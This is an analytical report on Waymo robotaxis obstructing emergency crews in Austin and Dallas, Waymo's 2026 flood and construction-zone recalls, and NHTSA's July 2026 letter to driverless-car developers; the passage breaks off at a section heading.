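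Stedman's March statement was about one ambulance and officials' April assurance was about the block on Nueces Street, so neither shows whether the queue at Guadalupe delayed anyone's treatment. Council members also saw a video of another Waymo that had stopped moving among crowds of pedestrians, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*.

The city had a system that should have kept these cars away. When a major emergency comes in, the city's dispatch computer automatically emails the robotaxi companies a geofence notice, an official instruction that driverless cars must leave or avoid a marked area. *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a presentation by a city staff member, gives the area's expected size as 1,000 feet and the expected duration as one hour. A block and a half from Buford's is well within that distance.

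Paige Ellis, who chairs the council's mobility committee, told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo created the zone about half an hour after the dispatchers' message. Patterson testified that the zone was "significantly smaller" than the city expected. Waymo replied that it had placed its first avoidance zones as soon as the city told it of an incident, and had expanded them as the city's further information made the scale clear.

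Both accounts can be true if Waymo drew a small zone at first and took half an hour to enlarge it. Waymo also put some of the responsibility on the city for not making the scale clear sooner. That part of its reply is weaker, because the city had set 1,000 feet as its standard request at least seven months earlier, so Waymo did not need to know how many people had been shot before drawing a zone that size. The city could not penalise the company for falling short, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

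By late April Waymo had changed its rules so that its zones for significant events would be at least as large as the city had requested. How quickly a zone takes effect matters just as much as its size. The car on Nueces Street got into trouble within about ten minutes of the first call, and a zone would have had to be in force by then to stop it.

### The public hearing in Austin

Waymo declined to attend a joint hearing of two council committees on 29 April. It said it had already briefed the five council offices that had asked for a meeting, more than 15 city officials and "the highest levels of state government". Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Axios that a public forum was probably not the best place to discuss the details. The company described its briefings as detailed and confidential, so the public heard far more detail about that night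 from the crews than from Waymo. Zo Qadri, the council member whose district includes Buford's, complained in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders* that Waymo had not committed, verbally or in writing, to adopting the fixes that city staff had proposed.

Much of the testimony was about hand signals. William White, a police lieutenant, said officers had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars struggled with people directing traffic and followed traffic lights more reliably than officers' instructions. This would explain what happened at Guadalupe, where firefighters were waving the cars through a junction with a working light. The cars had recognised officers' instructions in TÜV SÜD's closed-course tests, but the Austin crews were directing them at two in the morning, with ambulances queuing and crowds in the street.

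Holmes also described an October 2025 case in which a Waymo drove into a fire scene, backed over a hose and was still stuck there after the hose had filled with pressurised water. He said this compromised the firefighters' tactics and safety. His department had offered to lay out hoses and stage junctions with hand signals so that Waymo's cars could practise with firefighters, but he said "they have yet to take us up on that". Waymo said in a general response that it keeps updating its emergency procedures with feedback from local partners and already offers training to responders.

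Observers of the industry disagreed about the Nueces Street episode. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called blocking an ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure" and argued that a system that cannot handle lights and sirens in a crisis should come off the road until its maker proves that it can. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs Farm & City, a Texas non-profit that campaigns for safer transport, saw some progress. He told the Texas Tribune that four years earlier police had no way to get into such a car and move it.

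As Crossley says, the handover worked. An officer who had never driven that car got it off the street within about 90 seconds of arriving. But the procedure needs a spare officer, and few are free during a mass shooting. Ellis thought it a poor use of police and ambulance crews' time in an emergency. The procedure also moves only one car at a time, so it is of limited help when four or five have stopped at the same junction.

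### What the cities told NHTSA

Officials from Austin and San Francisco also complained to NHTSA, in a private meeting, about Waymo cars that froze, blocked fire stations and missed hand signals. WIRED described the meeting in April in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management chief, told the regulator that her city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon", according to the summary in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Officials also said it could take up to three minutes to get through to Waymo.

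Carroll's claim of backsliding was the most serious of these complaints, because NHTSA could otherwise have expected the problem to shrink as the software improved. The public evidence for the claim is thin, consisting of the experience of people who deal with the cars every day, with no published before-and-after figures. Waymo's ridership had doubled in a year, so crews would have met more badly placed cars even if each car had behaved as before.

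There are still two reasons to take the claim seriously. First, Waymo's school-bus fault of 2025 began with a software release, so an update can break something that used to work. Second, some violations continued in Austin after Waymo released a fix. By early March, the school district had issued Waymo cars 25 tickets for passing stopped buses. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". A remote agent's mistake caused at least one of the later violations, in January, and a software update would not have prevented it.

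Waymo told WIRED that since the ambulance incident it had contacted city officials to set up clearer lines of communication. Jalopnik says the city was San Francisco, but it also places the March shooting there, so Waymo may have meant Austin. Better communication would help with the three-minute wait but would not make a car respond to a raised hand, which is what crews try first.

Carroll also worried about the load on emergency dispatchers. When robotaxis stop in the road, people call 911 to report them, and city staff then have to call the company. She told city leaders that anything that causes a high volume of such calls can delay help for people in "true life-and-death situations". San Francisco had seen this during the power cut of December 2025.

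Police and firefighters had been moving Waymo's cars themselves well before the Austin shooting. TechCrunch used public records to identify at least six cases in which first responders had to do so. Its investigation also covered a grass fire near Redwood City, California, in August 2025. Waymo had already agreed that moving its cars should not be first responders' job.

The training material may not prepare first responders very well for these incidents. Jalopnik's writer, who has trained as a first responder, went through the slides for the online course that Waymo helped produce. They gave a decent overview of how the car works and how to disable it, but the writer found little advice on what to do when a car does not respond to the person in front of it, beyond calling the number on its side.

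### The Dallas apartment fire

In late May a gas explosion destroyed much of an apartment building in the Oak Cliff neighbourhood of Dallas. It killed three people, including an 18-month-old boy, and injured five. More than 100 firefighters worked at the scene. Jonathan Banda, a deputy constable, found an empty Waymo partly blocking the fire engines' route, and his body camera recorded his attempts to move it.

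Banda shouted at the car to go forward and tried to reach in and turn the steering wheel. He then pressed the passenger support button and waited more than a minute for an answer, according to Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*. A Waymo employee told him that the "system seems to be having a minor issue". Another two minutes and eight seconds passed before Banda had manual control. The episode lasted about three and a half minutes from when he first approached the car, longer than the blockage in Austin.

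Waymo disputed that the car had obstructed anyone. In a statement in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, it said the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area, as other cars were doing, and was giving way to passing traffic when the officer approached. Waymo said that while he dealt with the car and the remote staff, "the street remained clear and other vehicles passed by unimpeded". Banda said he could hear sirens coming, and that by the time Waymo released the car to him, another engine was coming down the street with hoses the crew needed to lay out.

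These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine or a crew laying hose. Banda cleared the street before the approaching engine reached it, so the car may not have delayed any firefighter. But he spent those minutes on a robotaxi instead of the fire, and without him the car would still have been in the street when the engine arrived.

In both Austin and Dallas the car found its way blocked or the area unsuitable, and sensibly started to turn round and leave. But it gave way to other vehicles mid-turn, when it was across the road and took up the most space. A human driver would normally finish the turn or back up to the kerb. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Axios after the Austin case that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" unfamiliar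 situations, and that machine learning is at its worst in them. Even if that is true in general, a half-finished turn in front of an emergency vehicle is a specific and repeatable problem that Waymo could train its cars for and test them on.

The cases also show how much the time to move a car varies. In Austin the officer scanned the code meant for responders and was in the front seat about 30 seconds later. In Dallas the constable used the passengers' button and spent most of the three and a half minutes waiting for someone to answer and then release the car. Two cases are too few to establish why the times differed. But an officer who comes across a robotaxi on the way to a fire is likely to press the first button he sees, so a system that is quick only for people who remember the training will often be slow.

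### How often robotaxis get in the way

There is no national count of these incidents because NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover them. The agency's July letter did not identify any specific cases either, according to Shepardson's Reuters report, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo also did not have to report most incidents involving its fully driverless cars to California, though the state's rules were due to change in 2026.

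A notice published by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority lists Austin, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas and San Francisco among the cities where obstruction had been reported. The list shows that the problem was not limited to one city's streets or one police force's habits, but it does not show how often obstruction occurred. Waymo was not the only company involved, as Zoox had an incident at a fire scene on 20 June.

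Between July 2024 and early March 2026, Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars, and the city's dashboard lists 58 of them (33.7%) as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Later in March, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had driven more than six million miles in the city without a human driver. Together, these figures give a rate of about 29 reported incidents per million miles, including about 10 safety issues.

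This rate covers complaints of all kinds, and the share involving obstruction of emergency crews is unknown. The dashboard also includes collisions, near misses and cars that stalled or ignored police directions. City staff warn on Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page that they do not validate the reports. They compile them from other city departments and from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and leave out anything that appears only on social media.

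Some evidence suggests that the city learns of only a small share of incidents. It recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car in 2024, while the Texas Tribune found nearly two dozen in the crash reports companies filed with NHTSA for Austin that year. The federal reports include very minor bumps, so missing records don't explain the whole gap. But companies do not have to report obstruction, so the city's figures for it may well be even less complete.

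Publicity, on the other hand, can raise the count. The dashboard's total for all companies since 2023 was 230 when the Tribune reported on it shortly after the shooting, and 248 when the Austin Chronicle covered the April hearing. Some of those 18 extra reports may have come from residents who had seen the video and were looking out for problems with robotaxis.

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. It says that over those six million miles in Austin, its cars had 80% fewer crashes involving an injury than other drivers. It has also said that its cars handle encounters with emergency vehicles smoothly at all hours. Adie Tomer, who studies transport at the Brookings Institution, told the Tribune that driverless cars already have a much lower fatality rate than human drivers.

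Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024. If the 80% figure is right, the technology could prevent most of the injuries from such crashes, which would far outweigh the harm from a few blocked ambulances. However, the figure comes from Waymo's own comparison, and the crash record is not evidence that the cars deal well with emergency crews, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure can avoid collisions and still block an ambulance. Waymo could improve how its cars respond to emergency crews without giving up the safety benefit.

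A fair comparison would also need a figure for human drivers, who also double-park outside fire stations and react badly to sirens. Police deal with those drivers one at a time, and Austin's dashboard doesn't count them alongside the robotaxis. The best comparison would be how often robotaxis and human drivers in the same place obstruct emergency crews per encounter, rather than per mile, because most miles are driven with no emergency vehicle in sight. Only the companies have the sensor records needed to calculate that rate for robotaxis.

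## Waymo's recalls of May and June 2026

Waymo has to explain its recalls to NHTSA, although it does not have to report a blocked ambulance. It filed Part 573 reports for two recalls in the spring of 2026, one about cars driving into floodwater and one about cars driving into freeway construction zones. Neither recall was for interference with first responders, but Waymo's software release for the second also changed how its cars react to emergency vehicles.

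The recalls are easy to confuse, because they came six weeks apart and their totals differ by only 80 vehicles.

| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA recall number | 26E026 | 26E035 |
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Systems covered | Fifth and sixth generation, in all cars capable of driverless operation | Fifth generation, in cars capable of driverless freeway operation |
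| Events described in the report | One, on 20 April | 13, from 11 April to 18 May |
| Decision to recall | 24 April | 8 June |
| Report to NHTSA | 1 May | 12 June |
| Remedy | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow | New software, sent out from 16 to 29 June |

Most of the cars were in both recalls, so adding the totals would count them twice. The flood recall covered every Waymo car that could run without a driver on 20 April. The construction-zone recall was limited to one generation of the system but included cars up to 19 May. Since it was still larger, at least 80 cars must have joined the driverless fleet between those dates.

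### Flooded roads

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. Its automated driving system detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into a creek. High water had caught another Waymo in the city about two weeks earlier, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

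Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA accepted these limits as an interim remedy in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy.

The interim remedy worked only if Waymo knew a flood was coming. On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, an empty car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the storm had flooded the streets before any flash flood advisory went out, and that official alerts were only one of the inputs it used. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. Weather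 controls would not help in that case, and the car would have to rely on the same software that had slowed a car in San Antonio but not stopped it.

Waymo had halted its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston by 21 May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

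Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews incidents on the road, began meeting about the Phoenix events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including improved awareness of closures and response to them. Waymo did not describe these measures further in either report NHTSA published.

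On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The cars were already on the freeway and drove between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one next to it.

Waymo reported to NHTSA that the ADS had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the ADS does not recognise the zone, it may steer round each cone as a separate obstacle and miss that the row of cones closes a lane. If it recognises the zone but gives it too little weight, it may enter the closed lane to avoid another hazard, such as a car merging too closely. A closed lane has little or no traffic, so software that compares paths mainly by collision risk could rate it as the safest option.

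Waymo did not say which fault caused each of the seven events, and it left blank the form's separate field for describing the cause. Its report attributes the Phoenix events only to a failure to recognise the signs.

One passenger's account of a ride in May suggests how the second fault might look from inside the car. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco. About five minutes into the journey on Highway 101, the lanes began to merge ahead of a construction zone. Slade told Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands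 of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo gave Slade three free rides worth up to $40 each.

Slade's description is consistent with a car that failed to merge and then found an empty lane, although his account cannot show what the software had detected. It does show that the problem went beyond construction, because the car kept driving in the closed lane while a police car was trying to stop it.

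Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries in the 13 events. This is somewhat reassuring, but 13 is a small number, and the people most at risk in a closed lane are workers on foot who have reason to expect no traffic there.

### From the first restriction to the new software

The Field Safety Committee met again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events, and restricted freeway driving until Waymo could find and deal with the root causes. The company publicly confirmed the pause on 21 May. SFist (2026) reported that the pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, while rides on ordinary streets continued.

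The Safety Board, which decides on recalls, reviewed the matter on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. It decided on a recall on 8 June. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives 8 June as the filing date, but Waymo's report to NHTSA was dated 12 June, within the five working days the rules allow. Waymo called the problem "an area of improvement" in a statement to Reuters, carried in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In its report to NHTSA, it estimated that all 3,871 vehicles had the defect.

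NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 17 June and said the remedy was still being developed. Waymo later dated its first software updates to 16 June, so the work was further along than that week's news coverage suggested. Waymo gave details in an amended report on 2 July, which NHTSA published. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one.

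Waymo also changed its operations by improving how it identified planned construction zones and giving remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It did not say what those staff could now do. In February, they could move a stopped car on a high-speed road only by prompting it to pull onto the shoulder at 2 mph.

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Freeway rides reopened to the public on 29 July, at first only in Phoenix and for people who had joined an interest list in the app, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo did not say in its report who, if anyone, was riding in the cars in the meantime.

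When Waymo resumed freeway rides, it said they would cover its whole service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. The company was therefore relying on the software to handle construction zones, not simply routing its cars around them.

### Did the quick fixes fail?

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that Waymo had now three times kept its cars running after a quick fix that turned out not to work. The three cases were the school-bus violations that led to the December 2025 recall, the floods and the construction zones. He thought the lesson for all companies was that restrictions on where and when a car drives are hard to get right, because nobody can track every hazard in real time.

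The order of events in both spring recalls supports Koopman's point. Waymo's flood restrictions of 20 April did not keep a car out of the water in Atlanta on 20 May, and the freeway measures it took after the Phoenix events did not prevent the seven in the Bay Area. Waymo could reply that the Bay Area cars failed differently, by driving between cones rather than past a ramp sign, but that would partly concede his point. Waymo had addressed the circumstances of the first incidents before the underlying problem, which was that its cars could not reliably tell when part of a freeway was closed.

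Koopman also complained that each recall came only after prominent news stories, though he noted that this does not prove the stories caused the recalls. The complaint is weaker for the flood recall, which Waymo decided on within four days of the San Antonio incident. But for the construction-zone recall, seven weeks passed between the committee's first meeting about Phoenix and the Safety Board's decision.

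An earlier recall would have made the problem public, though it might not have made the cars safer, since Waymo had already restricted them and did not yet have new software. Waymo did not disclose the details of the construction-zone incidents when it paused freeway rides in May, and passengers who took a freeway ride earlier that month had no recall notice in which to read that six cars had driven into closed sections in Phoenix.

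### What cones, closures and hand signals have in common

Traffic cones, ramp-closure signs and police hand signals temporarily change the local traffic rules, but they don't physically stop a car. The gap between two cones on a freeway is often wide enough to drive through, and the lane beyond may be clear for half a mile. Lidar and radar are good at measuring whether a car will fit through a space, but they can't determine whether driving there is allowed.

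To follow a temporary traffic instruction, an ADS has to detect the cone, sign or person, then work out what the signal means and whom it applies to. A single cone may have fallen off a truck, while 20 in a slanting line mean that the lane is ending. Someone waving at the roadside may be directing traffic or hailing a taxi. The ADS then has to let the instruction override whatever it would normally follow, such as its map, a green light or its preference for the path with the fewest hazards.

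A failure at any of these steps can put a car in the same wrong place, which is one reason a fix for one incident may not prevent the next. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs. In the Bay Area, the last step may have failed, because avoiding other hazards took priority over staying out of the zone. In the school-bus fault, keeping out of the bus's way similarly took priority over staying stopped. The San Antonio car detected the water and still did not stop, so better sensors alone would not have corrected this fault or the school-bus one.

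Companies can get much more notice of construction than of emergencies, because transport agencies know about most freeway construction in advance. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told Johns that these agencies were already feeding construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Such data could have helped with the planned closures in Phoenix if crews kept to the schedule.

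Cities can't warn Waymo in advance about emergencies such as shootings or apartment fires. The closest they can come is sending a geofence notice once one has begun, and by one council member's account, Waymo took about half an hour to act on Austin's in March. An officer who steps into a junction and raises a hand gives no notice, so the car has to interpret the gesture on the spot.

For first responders, the most useful part of the June remedy is probably the software that slows a car when it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down before the zone is confirmed gives the sensors and the remote staff more time. The same approach would need care at an emergency scene, where a car that slows to a stop at the first cone could end up in front of a fire engine. On a freeway, slowing for a construction zone that isn't there could surprise the driver behind.

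Both kinds of failure continued after the summer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals.

### The link to first responders

In its amended report of 2 July, Waymo added one sentence to the June version. It wrote that the new software also had an "improved response to authorized emergency vehicles" (police cars, fire engines and ambulances) when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo did not explain the change, but the highway patrol's pursuit of Slade's car is an obvious possible reason. Police cars also often park in construction zones with their lights flashing to protect the workers, so a car that enters one by mistake is quite likely to meet them.

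NHTSA sent its letter to the industry six days later. The recall may not have prompted the letter, but the two overlap. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) listed traffic cones among the things that driverless cars had failed to recognise and respond to. When it sent the letter, the agency also knew from Waymo's amended report that the company had found room for improvement in how its cars responded to emergency vehicles in at least one setting.

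But neither the letter nor the press release that came with it mentions Waymo, the recall or construction zones. Morrison wrote of a pattern "over the past several months", and officials from Austin and San Francisco had complained to the agency by April. The blocked ambulance in Austin and the Dallas apartment fire were on city streets, where a change for construction zones would probably have made no difference. The short gap between the documents also has a simpler explanation, since Waymo filed its amended report three days after it finished updating its cars.

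In the amended report, Waymo described the defect in the same words as in June, as entering construction zones and driving through them at speed. It presented the better response to emergency vehicles as a separate part of the new software, and so did not admit a defect in how the cars treated first responders. The recall also cannot have been Waymo's answer to the letter, because every driverless car it covered had the new software nine days before Morrison wrote.

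## The letter of 8 July 2026

Jonathan Morrison opened the two-page letter with two paragraphs of praise. He wrote that NHTSA supports the "immense potential" of automated vehicles and listed what it had done for the industry, from cutting red tape to hosting a summit. He called this a "Goldilocks approach", which clears obstacles to new technology while staying focused on safety. He then turned to "a recent, disturbing trend", and the rest of the letter is about first responders, except for a friendly closing paragraph.

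### Who received it

Morrison addressed the letter to "Driverless Automated Driving System Developers" without naming any, and Shepardson reported that NHTSA did not identify the recipients. The technology site Silicon Canals, relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote that Morrison sent the letter to every automated vehicle developer listed in NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting. NHTSA addressed that order to manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. If the TechCrunch report is right, Morrison probably wrote to many companies that had never run a robotaxi.

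Several journalists took Waymo to be the letter's real target. Axios wrote that there was "no mistaking" this, and TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* noted that the details pointed to Waymo. This is a reasonable inference because the blocked ambulance in Austin, the Dallas fire and most other publicly reported cases involved Waymo's cars. But Zoox had an incident too, and by writing to all the companies, Morrison avoided having to say whether Waymo's cars were worse than the others or only more numerous.

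### What Morrison alleged

His central claim was that NHTSA had found "a clear pattern" over several months and had documented "multiple instances". He gave no number, place or date. Similar failures in Austin, Dallas and San Francisco support the word "pattern", but they give less support to "recent" and "trend". San Francisco's fire department had already written up about 50 cases in roughly the first seven months of 2023, and no published figure shows whether robotaxis are now more likely to obstruct the emergency crews they meet than they were then.

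First responders had complained to NHTSA about Waymo's cars in March, at a private meeting described in WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. In a recording that WIRED obtained, a fire official called the cars "a safety issue for our crews as well as the victims". A police official said the technology had arrived "too quickly in too vast amounts". Silicon Canals traced the letter to the 4 July fireworks in San Francisco, when crowds left several Waymo cars stranded in gridlock and some ran out of battery. The fireworks may have affected the letter's timing, but they were probably not the main cause, since they took place only four days earlier.

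Morrison described three kinds of failure. Some cars had entered scenes where crews were working, some had got in the way of crews on the move, and some had failed to recognise what he called "basic safety conditions", such as flares, smoke and cones. Failing to recognise flares or cones can lead a car into an emergency scene, but it does not explain every obstruction. According to Waymo, its car in Austin yielded to the ambulance that it ended up blocking.

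Morrison's letter does not mention hand signals, which crews usually try first, or the time it takes to reach a company's staff, though both are among the cities' main complaints. He introduced his examples with "like", so he may not have meant the list to be complete. Still, a developer could improve its detection of flares and smoke and present that to NHTSA as its solution, while its cars continue to ignore a firefighter's hand signals.

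Morrison compared the companies with human drivers, who risk fines and even jail, and TNW took this to imply that companies would be accountable too. But he did not announce an equivalent penalty, and the penalties for human drivers would be hard to apply to companies. A company with thousands of cars would hardly notice California's $490 fine for failing to yield, and its closest equivalent to a driver's licence is a state permit, which NHTSA does not control.

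The letter was harsher than the agency's statements at the start of the year. In a January speech at CES, a technology trade show, NHTSA distinguished "odd and annoying behaviors", such as stopping in a lane for a long time, from unsafe behaviour that called for enforcement. In July Morrison wrote that once a car impedes an emergency vehicle, the problem "ceases to be a minor software anomaly". The two statements are compatible, but developers will find it hard to act on both, because a stop that is only annoying on an empty street may become dangerous a minute later if an ambulance arrives.

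### The meetings and the threat

The letter's only deadline applied to NHTSA itself. Morrison wrote that the agency would "schedule meetings" with developers "by month's end to hear your solutions". He wanted companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately, but did not say when they had to solve it.

Much of the coverage misreported what was due and when. 106.1 FM TALK's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026), a radio station's item tagged as AI-assisted, said changes were "needed by month's end". TNW's headline also gave the end of July as the deadline for a fix, although the story referred to presenting solutions. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* wrongly put the meetings at the end of the year. These errors matter when judging what came of the letter, because a company that brought a plan but no new software to its late-July meeting had done what Morrison asked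 by that date.

Morrison ended the passage by warning that NHTSA would "continue to exercise our enforcement authority" against developers that did not address "significant safety concerns". He did not say what would count as addressing them, or how long he would wait. The agency had made a similar threat in March, in a speech published as NHTSA's *National AV Safety Forum*, when it promised "a cop on the beat" and said it would not be shy about using its powers.

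### The meaning of "functional insufficiency"

Morrison wrote in the letter that the inability to detect emergency scenes and respond appropriately "represents a functional insufficiency". He did not define the term or say where it came from. ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines the term, and his use closely fits that definition.

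The ISO 26262 series of standards covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed component or a programming error. The series is based on the assumption that the car's functions would be safe if they worked as intended. But a car that relies on sensors and complex software can be dangerous without any such fault, because it may misread its surroundings or make a poor decision. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers this danger. ISO (2022) calls the standard's subject the "safety of the intended functionality" and defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

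A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, meaning that the developers did not specify what the system should do in some situation. ISO's example is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. An insufficiency can also be a performance limit, such as a sensor's range. Either kind can have no effect until a "triggering condition" activates it. ISO gives the example of an automatic braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a car ahead and brakes. The system's poor accuracy is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that made it misread the sign are the trigger.

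Both kinds could occur around first responders. If glare from flashing lights makes a car's cameras lose track of a fire engine at night, the car has a performance insufficiency, which better sensors would help correct. The car in Austin detected the ambulance but then followed a rule about yielding that did not suit a car halfway through a turn, so it more likely had a gap in its specification, which better sensors would not fix.

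According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the standard also covers remote assistance where that can lead to safety hazards. A slow or mistaken answer from a company's staff could therefore be part of a functional insufficiency, although Morrison wrote only about detecting and responding.

In his next sentence, Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". This also matters under the ISO standard, which separates the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios. Developers can list known scenarios and test them one at a time, but for hazards nobody has thought of, they have to test broadly and estimate the risk that remains. Morrison was in effect telling developers that emergency scenes belong on the list of known scenarios.

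He was right about the basic elements, since fire engines, flares and cones are common in any large city. A mass shooting with crowds in the road and several ambulances arriving at once is much rarer, and no developer can rehearse every version of it. But the car on Nueces Street had trouble when an emergency vehicle arrived while the car was turning round, which is a much more ordinary situation.

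There was still no federal driving standard to comply with, and ISO 21448 is voluntary guidance. Silicon Canals therefore went too far in writing that Morrison's classification "reframes what counts as a compliant autonomous system".

### From insufficiency to defect

The phrase could be a first step towards treating the behaviour as a safety defect, which would require companies to issue recalls. This is an interpretation, as Morrison did not say so in the letter or in his later public explanations of it.

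There is a fair case for treating this behaviour as a defect. A company might answer that nothing in the car was broken, or that the situation was too unusual to matter. The letter addresses the first defence with the term "functional insufficiency" and the second with the phrase "not edge cases". NHTSA also took a broad view of software defects in its 2016 guidance on applying its enforcement authority to automated safety technologies, including self-driving vehicles. The draft said that vulnerabilities posing an unreasonable risk to safety "constitute a safety-related defect" (NHTSA, 2016). The final version, quoted by the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2016), added that once engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has yet failed in use. If the agency still holds that view, a company that has worked out why its cars drive into fire scenes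 may already have a defect to report.

However, Waymo had already recalled its cars over how their software handled school buses, floodwater and construction zones, not over broken parts. NHTSA therefore did not need a new phrase to treat such problems as defects.

Morrison also did not use the legal terms "defect" or "recall". In ISO's scheme, a functional insufficiency is something for developers to find and reduce, and it does not by itself make a car unreasonably dangerous. That depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and Morrison gave no figures for either. He could not have made a formal finding against the whole industry anyway, because each company runs its own software and has a right to see the evidence and reply before NHTSA orders a recall.

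The purpose of the law raises a further difficulty. In the Standing General Order, NHTSA quotes the vehicle safety statute as giving it authority "to reduce traffic accidents and deaths and injuries resulting from traffic accidents". Stopping robotaxis from driving into fire scenes, where they might hit a firefighter, easily fits that purpose. But a patient who dies at home because an ambulance came late has not died in a traffic accident, so a company could argue that blocking an ambulance, however serious, is a matter for state traffic law. NHTSA could answer that a car stopped across a street is itself a collision hazard, but that would not address most of what worries the ambulance crew.

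Whatever Morrison intended by the letter, no developer could plausibly tell NHTSA or a court after 8 July that it had not known the agency considered obstructing first responders dangerous.

### What the letter could compel

The letter imposed no legal obligations. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, called it "a call to action rather than a binding rule". She was writing for Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises companies in the field.

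| | Letter of 8 July | Preliminary evaluation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to respond | Nobody, though Morrison addressed all developers | Usually one manufacturer | The manufacturer of the affected vehicles |
| What the company must do | Nothing by law | Answer NHTSA's questions | Describe the defect, give a chronology and provide a remedy |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Daily fines and a possible lawsuit | Fines of up to $27,874 per vehicle, with a ceiling of about $139 million |
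| Timing | Meetings about three weeks later | NHTSA aims to finish in eight months | Report due five working days after the company finds a safety defect |

A formal investigation also starts from specific incidents. When NHTSA looked into Waymo's driving earlier, it listed 22 incidents, some of them collisions with gates, chains and parked cars, according to the news site techyes. A company has to account for the incidents on such a list, whereas a developer that received Morrison's letter could assume he meant another company.

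NHTSA does not seem to have held back for lack of evidence. By Morrison's own account it had "multiple instances" of interference with first responders, and it had opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of a single media report. Shepardson reported that by July it was also investigating a collision on 23 January in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, so it was clearly willing to investigate the company.

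Morrison could also have taken a step between sending a letter and opening an investigation. Under the power behind the Standing General Order, he could have sent the same companies a binding request to report how many emergency vehicles their cars had met, how often a car had blocked one, and how long the car took to move. He could have sent the request on the same day as the letter, and it would have begun to fill the largest gap in the evidence.

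### Why Morrison chose a public call

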